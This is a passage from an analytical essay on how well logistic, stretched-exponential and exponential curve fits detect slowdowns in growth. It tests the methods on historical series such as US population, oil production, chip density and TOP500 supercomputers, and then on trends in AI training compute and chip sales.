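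Wagenvoort proposes that forecasters correct a ceiling estimate by simulating new series with the fitted growth rate and noise, measuring how far fits to those series miss their known ceilings, and adjusting the original estimate accordingly. When the data had reached five percent of the ceiling, this brought the median estimate close to the true value, and the middle half of the estimates fell between 0.6 and 1.25 times the true value. But the correction requires the right noise model, and it performs worse when the noise doubles from 0.1 to 0.2 on his logarithmic scale. He estimates the noise in global solar capacity at 0.52, and a scatter of a factor of two corresponds to about 0.7. He lists AI adoption among the processes that the bias affects, but his correction would be least dependable at noise levels this high.

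In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, Modis (2007) reports the same tendency after fitting between 15,000 and 20,000 logistic curves to historical series. He says that all fitting programs are biased towards a low ceiling and that noise increases the bias. To compensate, he fits each series several times with different weights on the data points and keeps the highest ceiling. That should reduce false alarms, but it would also make a forecaster slower to accept a real slowdown.

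Raising every estimate would not be safe either. *An Analytics Framework for Modeling Residential Photovoltaic Adoption and Decision Dynamics* (2026) refits a logistic curve to records of home solar installations, removing the latest months one at a time. The estimates become stable only once the data include the peak in installations. Before that, they err in the opposite direction from those in an earlier diffusion study. The paper suggests that the choice of growth model or fitting algorithm may explain the difference.

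### How much of the curve a fit needs

Modis had earlier worked with Alain Debecker on tables that give the likely error of a logistic fit for a given amount and quality of data. *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Modis, 1994) reports about 35,000 fits to simulated data. If the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the error in the fitted ceiling is below 20% with 90% confidence.

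A series that covers half of the curve has already reached its inflection point, so the rule can give a good estimate of where growth will end, but not an early warning that it is slowing. The rule also requires accurate data, and a series with scatter of a factor of two falls far short of that condition. In the fivefold example, reducing the scatter from a factor of two to 10% would cut the standard error of the ceiling at the inflection point from a factor of three to roughly 17%, which is broadly in line with the simulated result.

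### A close fit can still be the wrong curve

So far the forecaster has known that the true curve is logistic, but in practice the forecaster also has to choose the curve. Meade and Islam (1998), in *Technological Forecasting*, collected 29 growth models from the literature and sorted them into three classes by when the inflection point occurs. They then generated data from known processes and tried to recover the right model. Identifying a class of plausible models was easier than identifying the best one, and they concluded that "measures of fit alone give inadequate guidance for model identification". Combining forecasts from several models tended to work better than relying on one.

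Real series show the same weakness. *Technological forecasting models and their applications in capital recovery*, an Iowa State University dissertation, compares six growth models on 22 historical cases of technological growth and ten cases of telephone companies replacing their switching equipment. How well a model fitted past data was only weakly related to how well it forecast. *Asymptotic estimates of SARS-CoV-2 infection counts and their sensitivity to stochastic perturbation* fits logistic curves to French COVID-19 cases from March 2020, leaving out days from either end of the record. Omitting the most recent days changed the fits more than omitting the earliest, but R², the share of the variation that a curve accounts for, stayed above 0.99 in every fit.

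A fit can look excellent and still get the growth rate wrong, even though early data normally determine that rate well. *Observation delays can bias inference of selective advantage in evolutionary competition* (2026) simulates two competing variants of a disease, with cases of each recorded after a different delay. A logistic fit to the newer variant's share overestimates or underestimates its advantage, depending on which delay is longer. In some simulations the fit is still very good.

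A more flexible curve can reduce the bias from fitting the wrong shape, but its extra parameter adds error of its own. *Logistic vegetation trajectories and their implications for land surface phenology* (2026) tests this with 4,800 fits to simulated seasonal plant growth, estimating when growth reached 10%, 50% and 90% of its full range. When the true curve was strongly asymmetric, in one case, an ordinary logistic misdated the 10% point by 15 days on average. Adding a shape parameter cut this bias to five days but raised the typical error from 16 to 22 days, because the estimates scattered more. When the true curve was an ordinary logistic, the extra parameter raised the typical error at the 10% point from 3.1 to 6.4 days but barely changed it at the midpoint.

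Those fits used the whole curve, but a forecaster looking for a slowdown has only its beginning, where the extra parameter was most harmful. The same trade-off applies to a stretched exponential with a free time zero, although the simulation did not include one.

### A test on synthetic AI data

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tested a different kind of detector, a straight line with a single break, and looked for accelerations instead of slowdowns. Their method combines scores from many AI benchmarks into a single capability score for each model. To find out how soon it would detect an acceleration, they simulated models whose capability rises steadily and then suddenly rises faster. In their example settings, 600 models appear over ten years, each is tested on a quarter of the 30 benchmarks, and capabilities vary randomly around the trend. The detector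 estimates capabilities from the simulated benchmark scores, then estimates the slopes and the date of the break mainly from frontier models, those that set a new record when released. It flags an acceleration if the slope after the break is more than twice the slope before it.

The detector flagged a doubling of the pace within two to three months when noise was at its baseline level and all models accelerated. Ho and colleagues varied the noise from half the baseline to four times the baseline, and detection took 4.1 times as long at the highest noise level as at the lowest. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did.

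The minimum-delay formula from the previous section explains much of this speed. The example settings have 60 models a year, capability growth of 0.35 units a year and noise of 0.05 units, which equals about seven weeks of progress. If every model counted, the formula would give a delay of about two months for a doubling at a threshold of two standard errors. But in the fivefold series, scatter of 0.3 to 0.5 orders of magnitude equals five to nine months of progress, and there are only ten observations a year. The formula also predicts that eight times as much noise makes the wait four times as long, close to the 4.1 times in the simulation.

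It does not match how the wait depends on the size of the acceleration. A fourfold acceleration changes the slope three times as much as a doubling, so the wait should halve, but Ho and colleagues found only a slight difference. This is probably because the detector compares slopes without checking how uncertain they are. Soon after a supposed break, the second slope depends on a handful of models, so noise alone can push it past the threshold.

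The false alarms support this explanation. In simulations without any acceleration, the detector flagged one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation window. If a real doubling occurred in one of every five monitored periods and the detector never missed it, about 60% of its flags would still be false. Ho and colleagues recommend the detector only as a prompt for further investigation and suggest that established methods for sequential testing could do better. A detector held to a 5% false-alarm rate would need longer than two to three months to flag an acceleration. On real data, the estimated ratio was 1.95, just under the threshold.

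### Why slowdowns would take longer to detect

The detection time of two to three months does not apply to slowdowns, which Ho and colleagues did not simulate. Halving the pace changes the slope half as much as doubling it does, so by the same formula a halving takes 59% longer to detect. A complete stop changes the slope as much as a doubling does.

Using record-setting models makes the difference larger, because new models beat the old record more often after an acceleration, which gives the detector more points, and less often after a slowdown. Suppose the best model so far is 0.1 units above the trend, or two standard deviations of the noise. The average new model matches it after about three and a half months at the original pace, under two months at double the pace, and almost seven months at half the pace. If progress stops, only an unusually good model can set a new record, and the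 frontier series may end with its last point still on the old trend. If halving the pace also halved the number of new records, the minimum delay would be about twice as long as for a doubling of the pace, before any allowance for false alarms.

Slowdowns that affect only some developers are even harder to detect. If a quarter of models slow down, the others continue to set records and the frontier hardly changes, whereas if a quarter accelerate, they soon set the records and raise the frontier. A frontier series therefore shows a slowdown only when all the leading developers slow down, or when the one that was ahead slows down and no other takes its place.

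Forecasters can recover some of the lost information by treating the absence of new records as data. They could record the best capability to date every month, so that a stalled frontier appears as a flat line, or compare the time since the last record with the gaps that the old trend would produce. They could also fit all comparable models instead of only the record-setters. This keeps the number of observations steady through a slowdown, but a surge of smaller, cheaper models could then be mistaken for a slowdown.

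## Tests on older growth series whose turning points are now known

Forecasters fitted curves to older growth series without knowing the true curve, and most of their forecasts can now be checked against later data. These series are not a random sample, since people remember Hubbert's peak and Moore's law because something striking happened. Few of the forecasters compared their curve with an exponential. Comparisons below that name no source are calculated from published figures.

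### Population

In 1920 the biologists Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed fitted a logistic curve to the United States censuses from 1790 to 1910. The curve had a ceiling of 197 million people and an inflection point in 1914. It predicted 122 million people for 1930, 136 million for 1940 and 149 million for 1950, and the censuses counted 123, 132 and 151 million. If the population had kept growing by 21% per decade, as it did from 1900 to 1910, it would have reached 198 million in 1950. After 1950 the baby boom and immigration raised the population above the curve, and the population passed the ceiling in the late 1960s.

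Pearl and Reed's logistic forecast the US population well for thirty years, but it did not give early warning of the slowdown. The population doubled three times between 1790 and 1860 and grew more slowly after that. It was 18% below an exponential extrapolated from that period by 1890, and a third below by 1910. Anyone who checked that exponential against each new census would have known about the slowdown a generation before Pearl and Reed. Their curve added a good estimate of how the slowdown would continue.

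World population growth accelerated for so long that forecasters built the acceleration into their curves. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbola, N = C/(t_s − t), whose growth rate rises without limit as t approaches t_s. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, recounts that they jokingly set the day of infinite population at 13 November 2026, von Foerster's birthday. That day has now passed, with about 8.3 billion people alive. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) still finds the equation the preferable description of about 290 years of growth, but the good fit over that period did not indicate that growth was about to slow.

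Checking the forecast against population totals would have revealed the turning point very late. The formula gives about 3.5 billion for 1974, 4.7 billion for 1987 and 6.6 billion for 1999, when the true figures were 4, 5 and 6 billion. Population ran ahead of the forecast until the 1990s, although its growth rate had peaked at 2.1% around 1970. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, noticed that peak. They expected a change of regime around 2052, give or take ten years, and took the falling growth rate as a sign that the transition had begun. Their direct fits could not determine the date of the change, because many different curves matched the data almost equally well. A simple power law with the date left free put it at 2078.

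The stretched-exponential fits here were made in hindsight. Sojecka and Drozd-Rzoska found a β of 1.4 for 1790–1948 and 1.52 for 1929–1978, compared with their β of 0.85 for the years since 1970, reported earlier, so β did fall below 1 after the turn. But it had also been 0.8 for 1520–1700, before rising to 1.2 for 1690–1760. A forecaster in 1700 with the data since 1520 would have correctly detected a slowdown, but that slowdown was about to end.

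The recent fit also understates the current slowdown. With time counted from 1970, which reproduces the paper's forecasts, the fitted curve is still growing by 1.2% a year in 2023, when world population actually grew by about 0.9%. Population would have to grow by an average of 1.5% a year from 2023 to reach the paper's forecast of 8.97 billion in 2030.

*Verhulst-type equation and the universal pattern for global population growth* reports that a single logistic cannot describe the whole population record. But since a crossover around 1966, the growth rate has fallen roughly in a straight line as population has risen, as it does in a logistic. A line through the growth rates of 1970 and 2023 reaches zero at about 11 billion people. Yakovenko instead modifies the hyperbola so that population peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 and then falls symmetrically. All three curves describe the same slowdown,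 but for 2100 his gives less than 4 billion people, the logistic about 11 billion and the stretched exponential about 20 billion.

### Oil and epidemics

The geologist M. King Hubbert forecast in 1956 that US oil production would peak around 1970 and world production between 1985 and 2000. US production peaked in 1970, at 9.6 million barrels a day. Checking production against an exponential fit could not have predicted that date fourteen years ahead, because an exponential has no peak.

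To date the peak, Hubbert combined past production with geologists' estimates of how much oil the country could ever produce, 150 or 200 billion barrels. He drew bell-shaped curves of annual production that added up to those totals. The lower estimate put the peak around 1965 and the higher one around 1970. A bell curve of annual production is the slope of a sigmoid of cumulative production, so the estimates gave him the sigmoid's ceiling from outside the series. As with the logistic examples earlier, a large error in that ceiling moved the date only a little.

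US oil production fell to about 5 million barrels a day in 2008. Shale drilling then raised the ceiling by making it possible to extract oil from rock that the old estimates had left out, and by 2018 production had passed the 1970 record.

The method failed much sooner for world oil production. Sandberg and colleagues describe a steady stream of forecasts of an imminent world peak while production kept increasing, although not all of those forecasts came from direct sigmoid fits. Growth did slow severely after the 1973 oil crisis, but fits to earlier production could not have anticipated an embargo. World production had grown by more than 7% a year before the crisis, and in 1983 it was slightly lower than in 1973. An exponential fitted to the earlier data would have been too high by a factor of two by 1983, so checking it against actual production would have revealed the change within a few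 years.

Epidemic forecasts in 2020 went wrong faster. Sandberg and colleagues cite a study from July of that year that predicted a worldwide COVID-19 peak in late October and 14.12 million infections in total. By September 2021, the count was at least ten times that total. Sigmoid fits had worked well for the Chinese outbreaks, which were already over.

### Economic output

Lange, Pütz and Kopp (2016), in *Do Mature Economies Grow Exponentially?*, compared exponential with linear growth in output per person in 18 rich countries. Linear growth adds the same amount every year, so the percentage growth rate falls but output has no ceiling. For each country, they tried 50 growth rates for the yearly increase, from 0 (linear growth) to 6%, and used AIC to choose among them.

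With data for 1960–2013, AIC selected linear growth for 11 of the 18 countries. With data ending in 2007, before the financial crisis, it selected linear growth for only four. Adding the last six years switched eight countries, including the United States, to linear growth and switched Italy away from it. Finland's preferred rate fell from 2.8% to zero. The models use yearly changes in dollars, not percentages, and Lange and colleagues warn that a few extreme years can dominate such a fit. A forecaster using this test would have had little warning in 2007 and warnings for most countries in 2013, but even then the test could not show whether growth had changed permanently or a deep recession had cost a few years of output.

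The economist Thomas Philippon makes a stronger case for linear growth in *Additive Growth* (2022). He argues that total factor productivity, the part of output that labour and capital do not explain, grows by constant amounts, and that forecasts based on this beat exponential ones. If he is right, the growth rate has been falling gradually for decades. A bendable curve has its largest advantage over checks on an exponential when the growth rate falls gradually like this.

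Rzoska (2016), in *Econo- and socio- physics based remarks on the economical growth*, instead finds a sudden break in world output in 1973. She describes output since 1950 as two exponentials, growing 9% a year before the break and 3.5% after. She first subtracts the 1948 level of output, which exaggerates the early rate. Adding it back gives total growth of about 5.8% a year before the break, so the slowdown was real but smaller than a drop from 9% to 3.5%.

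Rzoska also fitted a power law to output since 1989 and forecast that 2020 output would be about 13% below the International Monetary Fund's forecast of $100 trillion. Actual output was about $85 trillion, close to her figure, but the pandemic had just cut output, and her published parameters give more than $100 trillion. Her forecast is therefore weak evidence for bending curves.

### Processor speeds and chip density

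Clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes per second, is a clear example of a sudden stop. Intel's fastest desktop processors went from 66 megahertz in early 1993 to 3.06 gigahertz in late 2002, or about 49% a year, with no clear downward bend. Two years later the top speed was 3.8 gigahertz, when the trend implied 6.7, and Intel had cancelled its planned 4-gigahertz chip. The data available in 2002 contained no bend for a logistic fit to detect, but checking new processors against the exponential would have revealed the break well within those two years.

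Engineers had an earlier warning from physics. Higher clock speeds produce more heat, and in 2001 Intel's Patrick Gelsinger told a conference that chips on the existing path would reach the power density of a nuclear reactor, and later that of a rocket nozzle. He extrapolated heat and compared it with how much a computer could remove, so he did not need to fit a sigmoid to clock speeds.

Computing performance kept growing after clock speeds stopped rising, as manufacturers put several cores on each chip. *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing* (Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues, 2015) found that performance per processor in supercomputers kept growing 1.45-fold a year while performance per core stagnated. A forecaster who correctly detected saturation in clock speed could still have been wrong about the performance of the whole machine.

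Moore's law has slowed before. In 1965 Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he changed this to every two years. He had looked at the sources of the growth and thought that one of them, cleverer layouts, was nearly exhausted. Mollick (2006) lists die size and line dimensions among the four main factors behind the growth.

Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, later found a similar break by fitting curves. For each year from 1959 to 2013, they took the densest Fairchild or Intel chip and measured its transistors per square millimetre, since a chip can also gain transistors by getting larger. They fitted two exponentials, with density doubling every 17 months until 1973 and every 33 months afterwards. If 1973 is right, Moore recognised the change within about two years.

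Burg and Ausubel instead prefer a sum of logistic waves. The AICc, a version of AIC for small samples, was −26 for the two exponentials, −40 for two waves and −46 for six waves. In the six-wave version, density rises at least tenfold in about six years and then hardly grows for at least three, until a new manufacturing technology starts the next wave.

These scores are weaker evidence for the waves than they appear. The six logistics have 18 parameters, fitted to at most 55 yearly values. Burg and Ausubel also chose the starting values by searching for rapid rises followed by plateaus, and AICc does not penalise that search. More importantly, the comparison tests how well the curves describe the past. Nobody fitted them in, say, 1985 and compared their forecasts with what happened over the next decade.

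Later chips provide a partial test. The last wave in the two-wave fit levels off at 10 million transistors per square millimetre. In 2014, one year after the data end, Intel introduced a processor with 1.3 billion transistors on 82 square millimetres, or nearly 16 million per square millimetre. Burg and Ausubel had written that another wave was due, so this does not refute their account, but it does show that the current wave's ceiling is of little use for forecasting the series. They also fitted a logistic to the midpoints of the six waves and projected, from only those six points, that density may saturate after one or two more waves.

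Successive S-curves can look exponential when combined. If each wave has a ceiling m times as high as the last, and the waves come Δ years apart, the whole series grows at an average rate of (ln m)/Δ. The six midpoints run from 1966 to 2008, about eight years apart, so a tenfold gain per wave amounts to a doubling about every two and a half years. Particle accelerators followed the same pattern. *Big and Small* (2010) describes how each accelerator technology grew exponentially up to a ceiling before another replaced it, while the highest energy available from any of them rose by a factor of 10¹⁰ in 60 years.

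A logistic fit can correctly identify the end of one wave of growth and still raise a false alarm about the series as a whole. Checks for departures from an exponential trend can also raise false alarms. If a series that normally doubles every two and a half years stays flat for three, it falls more than 50% below trend, but it may then catch up. To tell a pause from a lasting slowdown, the forecaster has to wait longer than a usual plateau lasts or know whether a successor technology is ready.

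Deliberate effort can also keep a series on trend. Mollick describes Moore's law as a self-fulfilling prophecy, and the Computer History Museum quotes Intel's former chief executive Craig Barrett calling it a fundamental expectation throughout the company. A company that treats a trend as a target can spend more to stay on it, so growing difficulty may raise costs before it slows the trend.

Even recent conclusions about Moore's law depend on the measure used. *Technologies and Computing Paradigms* (2022) finds that transistors per chip still followed the law in 2022, although the doubling time had lengthened from 12 months to 18 or 24. Zhang (2022), in *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!*, sees density growth slowing and proposes a modified law.

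### The TOP500 supercomputer list

The closest older equivalent to AI training compute is probably the TOP500, a list of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers that has appeared twice a year since 1993. Its editors rank the machines by their measured speed in solving a large system of linear equations. Those speeds depend on both the chips and the buyers' budgets, as AI training compute does.

According to Strohmaier and colleagues, who edit the list, performance grew 1.91-fold a year until 2008. After that, the performance of the last-place system grew only 1.55-fold a year. The average performance of all 500 systems began a similar slowdown only in 2013. Over eleven years, the old rate multiplies performance by about 1,000 and the new rate by about 100.

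The slowdown took years to attract attention. TOP500's *Highlights* (2014) for June put the combined performance of all systems at 274 petaflop/s (a petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations), up from 223 a year earlier, and called this a "noticeable slowdown" from the long-term trend. In November the total was 309, up from 250 a year earlier. Both increases are about 23%, whereas the old trend implied 91%. eWeek's article on the November list, *China's Tianhe-2 Still World's Fastest Supercomputer*, also reported that the performance of the last-place system had grown more slowly since 2008. By then that system was about 3.5 times slower than the old trend implied.

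A routine check could have detected the slowdown in last place much sooner. Yearly growth had fallen by 0.09 orders of magnitude. If the series scattered around its trend by 12%, the minimum-delay formula from the section on mathematics gives 1.7 years for a 90% chance of detection. That is a best case. Three years would be a more realistic target, and would still have meant a warning around 2011.

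The choice of series mattered more here than the choice of curve. A few very large machines can raise the total or the average. China's Tianhe-2 alone supplied about 15% of the combined performance when it entered the list in June 2013. The performance of the last-place system depends on hundreds of buyers' purchases, so one unusually large purchase barely changes it.

Breaking performance into its components also showed that the slowdown came from buyers enlarging their machines less quickly. Performance per processor socket, the slot that holds one processor chip, grew 1.45-fold a year both before and after 2008, but growth in the number of sockets per system fell from 1.29-fold a year to 1.07-fold. In *TOP500 Meanderings*, Feldman (2017) points to electricity as a major limitation. The largest power draw on the list rose from about 2 to 17.8 megawatts in ten years. The time an average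 system stayed on the list had tripled since 2008, but Feldman found no definitive cause for the slowdown.

No published study fits all three curves to the list as it stood in 2014. To illustrate what they would have given, we can fit them to an idealised last-place series in which performance grows 1.91-fold a year for fifteen years, then 1.55-fold a year for six, with no noise. The table gives each curve's growth rate at the end of those 21 years and its forecast for the next ten. Actual last-place performance rose from 153 teraflop/s in November 2014 to about 2,300 in November 2024, a factor of 15.

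| Curve | Yearly growth at the end of the data | Forecast for ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Old exponential, restarted from the latest level | 1.91× | 650× |
| Stretched exponential (β about 0.87) | 1.7× | 180× |
| New exponential, fitted after the break | 1.55× | 80× |
| Logistic | 1.2× | 1.3× |

The logistic and the stretched exponential both allow for slowing growth, but the logistic forecast is too low by a factor of about twelve and the stretched exponential forecast is too high by about the same factor. The logistic puts the ceiling only a third above the latest value, a level the series would pass within a year at its current growth rate. An exponential fitted only to data after the break is the most accurate, but fitting it requires knowing when the break occurred, and its forecast is still five times too high because growth slowed again.

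Some forecasts of supercomputer speed were too optimistic. *Conceptual and Technical Challenges for High Performance Computing* (2020) reports that people expected a machine to reach an exaflop, or 10¹⁸ operations a second, by 2018. The paper's own projection from the TOP500 list's trend was 2020, but the first such machine on the list, Frontier, appeared in 2022. *Finally, how many efficiencies supercomputers have?* (2020) criticises experts who had noticed the slowdown of 2013 but still extended a straight line to predict machines 10,000 times faster in little more than a decade.

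An argument about performance limits led to the opposite error. Végh (2017), in *How Amdahl's law restricts supercomputer applications and building ever bigger supercomputers*, starts from the fact that some part of every computation cannot be divided among processors. If that part takes a share s of the running time on one processor, adding processors can never make the computation more than 1/s times faster. *Limitations of performance of Exascale Applications and supercomputers they are running on* (2018) concluded that existing technology could not reach an exaflop. *The performance wall of parallelized sequential computing* (2019) calculated that measured performance would level off at around 0.35 exaflops.

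Japan's Fugaku passed that level in June 2020, with 0.42 exaflops, and Frontier reached 1.1 exaflops two years later. Amdahl's law held, but a ceiling calculated from existing designs rises whenever s falls, and in Végh's own data s had been falling roughly exponentially for 25 years as engineers improved the machines.

Growth slowed in 2013 but stayed exponential. *Green HPC* (2024) finds a clear break in the second half of that year, followed by growth close to Moore's law, and *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (2025) finds the same. Interpreting the slowdown as a sign of saturation would have been wrong for more than a decade.

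### What separated early warnings from false alarms

How useful a bending curve was depended heavily on how fast the series was growing. The next table shows how long each series took to fall a third below its earlier exponential trend. In most of the series, a gap that large is too big to overlook.

| Series | Growth before and after | Start of slowdown | A third below old trend |
|---|---|---|---|
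| Intel clock speed | 49%, then 11% a year | End of 2002 | 2004 |
| Chip density | Doubling in 17, then 33 months | 1973 | About 1975 |
| Last-place supercomputer | 91%, then 55% a year | 2008 | 2010 |
| World output | 5.8%, then about 3.5% a year | 1973 | About 1990 |
| US population | 35%, then 21–27% a decade | 1860s | 1910 |
| World population | 2.1%, falling to 0.9% a year | About 1970 | Not by 2023 |

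In the computing series, an exponential fit was visibly wrong within about two years, so a curve that allows for slowing growth had little time to reveal the slowdown sooner. The population and economic output series took decades to fall as far below an exponential, and most of them slowed gradually. For those series, a curve such as Pearl and Reed's logistic could improve forecasts long before the exponential was visibly wrong.

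Warnings that came before any slowdown appeared relied on information from outside the series. Hubbert used an estimate of recoverable oil, Gelsinger used the heat that a chip gives off, and Moore knew that one of the sources of growth he had listed was running out. Such information could still mislead. Végh's ceiling of 0.35 exaflops also came from an analysis of causes but was wrong, and shale drilling eventually invalidated Hubbert's estimate for the United States. Success depended on whether people could move the limit within the forecast period. Gelsinger's limit held because nobody found an affordable way to cool much faster chips, whereas supercomputer designers were already improving the quantity that Végh's ceiling depended on.

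Forecasts of a slowdown also did better than forecasts of where growth would end. Pearl and Reed correctly predicted several decades of slower growth but got the maximum wrong. On the TOP500, growth slowed but did not stop. A forecaster who reported only the lower growth rate, without a maximum, would have avoided the worst errors in both cases.

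## AI compute: past breaks in the trend and forecasts from known limits

Growth in AI training compute has slowed once before, just as forecasters were extrapolating the earlier trend. Several groups analysed the data before and after the slowdown, so their work shows how long it took to notice the change and agree on its size.

### The extrapolation of 2018

In May 2018, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* reported that the training compute of well-known AI systems had grown 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from late 2017. Compute had doubled every 3.4 months, growing about 11.5-fold a year. OpenAI thought the trend could continue because new companies were designing chips for AI and researchers kept finding ways to use more chips in parallel. There was also room to spend more, since the largest training runs used hardware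 worth only a few million dollars, while the world spent a trillion dollars a year on hardware. OpenAI acknowledged that cost and physics would eventually limit growth, but thought it would be a mistake to be confident that growth would stop soon.

Growth in the compute used for the largest training runs slowed almost immediately. Lyzhov (2021), in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, counted less than one doubling between 2018 and 2021, after about ten in the previous three years. He estimated that a system on the old trend would have needed roughly 100 times as much compute as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and would have cost between $0.2 billion and $1.5 billion. The gap may have been even larger. GPT-3 used only about 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, and growth from AlphaGo Zero at the old rate of 11.5-fold per year would have required over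 3,000 times as much as GPT-3 by the time he wrote.

A simple check on the exponential could have detected this well before 2021. Suppose systems scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of a factor of three, and a forecaster raises the alarm when the record falls two standard deviations, or about a factor of ten, below it. At the 2018 rate, the trend rises tenfold every eleven months. The alarm would have come around September 2018 if AlphaGo Zero was on the trend in October 2017, and about a year later if it was ten times above the trend.

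Uncertainty about how much compute individual systems used could have delayed detection of the slowdown. In the discussion of Lyzhov's post, compute estimates for AlphaStar, a 2019 program that plays the video game StarCraft II, ranged from 6 × 10²² to 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The highest estimate would have kept the trend roughly on track.

In 2018, a stretched-exponential or logistic fit would have given no warning of a slowdown, because growth in compute was accelerating. By OpenAI's figures, compute grew about fourfold a year from AlexNet to VGG, an image classifier from 2014, and about 24-fold a year from VGG to AlphaGo Zero. A stretched exponential would have had a β above 1, and a logistic fit would have shown no ceiling. By early 2020, with no new record for over two years, a logistic fitted to the records would have shown the slowdown but put the ceiling close to AlphaGo Zero's level. In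 2023, GPT-4 used about 100 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero.

In *Interpreting AI compute trends* (July 2018), Carey used costs to estimate how long the trend could last. He estimated that AlphaGo Zero had cost about $10 million and that the cost of the largest experiments was growing tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. At that rate, the largest experiment would cost $20 billion, roughly the annual research budget of Amazon or Google, in about 3.5 to 4.5 years, and $200 billion, or one percent of US GDP, in five to six. Much cheaper chips might add another three or four years. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had told a congressional hearing that he expected the trend to last five more years. Carey thought private companies could not sustain it that long, and he was right, but growth slowed long before they ran out of money. His calculation gave only the latest date by which the trend had to end,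 so it could not have predicted the earlier slowdown.

### How long it took to establish the slowdown

In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) analysed 123 systems, up from 15 in OpenAI's original analysis. They found that compute had doubled about every six months since 2010, but about every ten months in a separate group of very large models that began with AlphaGo in late 2015. In their view, OpenAI's rate was too high and Lyzhov's too low because both analyses used few systems and treated the two groups as one trend. However, they chose the members of the large-model group by intuition and justified the choice afterwards. They also warned that the group's slower growth might be noise.

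In 2024 the research organisation Epoch AI repeated the analysis with three times as many compute estimates. It found that training compute for all notable models had grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010. Epoch AI compared a plain exponential with three alternatives: a change of slope, a jump combined with a change of slope, and hyperbolic growth. None was reliably better, and the exponential had the best BIC by 3 to 9 points.

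The result was different for frontier models, which Epoch AI defined as those among the ten largest at their release. A curve with a change of slope fit better than a plain exponential in all 1,000 resampled versions of the data. The best estimate for the date of the break was the start of 2018, with a range from late 2016 to mid-2019. Estimated growth after the break was 4.2-fold a year. These figures leave out two versions of AlphaGo. Including them lowers the later growth rate to 3.3-fold a year, because they raise the trend just before the break. Epoch AI did not test a curve that bends smoothly downwards.

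The errors in Epoch AI's fits imply a scatter of about 0.7 orders of magnitude around the frontier trend, or a factor of five, with six or seven models a year. That is noisier than the examples in the mathematics section. Epoch AI estimates that compute grew 6.9-fold a year for frontier models released before GPT-3. If growth fell from that rate to 4.2-fold a year in 2018, the minimum-delay formula, adjusted for an old trend estimated from eight years of data, gives about four years for an even chance of detection and seven for a 90% chance. This roughly matches what happened. In early 2022 Sevilla and colleagues could not rule out noise, and in 2024 Epoch AI reported strong evidence of a slowdown.

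Epoch AI tentatively suggests that growth slowed because early deep-learning experiments were small compared with the hardware already available, so researchers could scale them up quickly until they needed large dedicated clusters. A ceiling was probably not the cause. Around 2020, compute growth among the ten largest language models similarly fell to about fivefold a year once they had caught up with the largest models of other kinds. A series can slow down because it has finished catching up, and then grow steadily for years.

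A wrong growth rate can still cause large forecast errors. Google's Gemini Ultra used an estimated 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2023. Extrapolating from GPT-3 at the 2018 rate of 11.5-fold a year would have overestimated this about thirtyfold, and at the rate of 6.9-fold a year, about fivefold. Using the rate for all notable models up to mid-2020, 3.2-fold a year, would have given a forecast nearly three times too low.

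### Why chip sales slowed and training compute did not

In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimated that training compute for the leading language models had grown fivefold a year since 2020. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

Part of the slowdown in chip sales was a return to normal after 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a rush for chips just as Nvidia, the largest maker, was introducing its H100. The total computing power of Nvidia's chips has grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019, according to Epoch AI. The slowdown therefore looks dramatic to a forecaster who takes 2023 as the baseline, but like the end of a surge to one who starts in 2019.

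Training compute can also grow faster than chip supply if leading developers get a larger share of the chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. The length of training runs has also grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Four times 1.4 is 5.6, so a developer like OpenAI could sustain fivefold yearly growth in training compute even if it used a slightly smaller share of its chips for its largest run each year.

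This gap can last for years, but not indefinitely. Epoch AI considers a case in which OpenAI and Anthropic together hold 20% of the world's AI compute and grow fourfold a year while the total triples. Their share doubles in about 2.5 years and reaches 80% within five. If the total grows only 2.5-fold a year, as chip sales have since 2024, they reach 80% after about three years, in 2029. After that, their computing power can't grow much faster than the world's.

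Individual training runs have more room to grow. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each and 30% utilisation, those chips could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a year, some thirty times the roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP used to train xAI's Grok 4. A company can therefore keep its largest run on trend for a while by taking chips from other work, and the shortage would not show up in the training series.

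The training compute series may also be out of date. Grok 4 appeared in July 2025 and was still the largest known run in a mid-2026 summary by Epoch AI. If compute grew fivefold a year, the largest run in November 2026 should be eight or nine times as big as Grok 4. Companies may have trained such models without disclosing the compute, or growth may have slowed in mid-2025 without the published trend showing it.

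AI companies may also have chosen to spend the compute on other things. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes companies using large amounts of compute on experiments to find better training methods before they commit to expensive runs. Grok 4 was not judged markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. The largest run could therefore stop growing even if compute has not become scarce.

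### What each curve would make of the chip series

As an illustration, the three curves can be fitted to Epoch AI's quarterly estimates of chip sales. The fits use only Nvidia's sales. Nvidia supplies over 60% of AI computing power and is the only maker in the database with figures from early 2022. The estimates are in H100 equivalents, so each chip counts as the number of H100s with the same peak speed.

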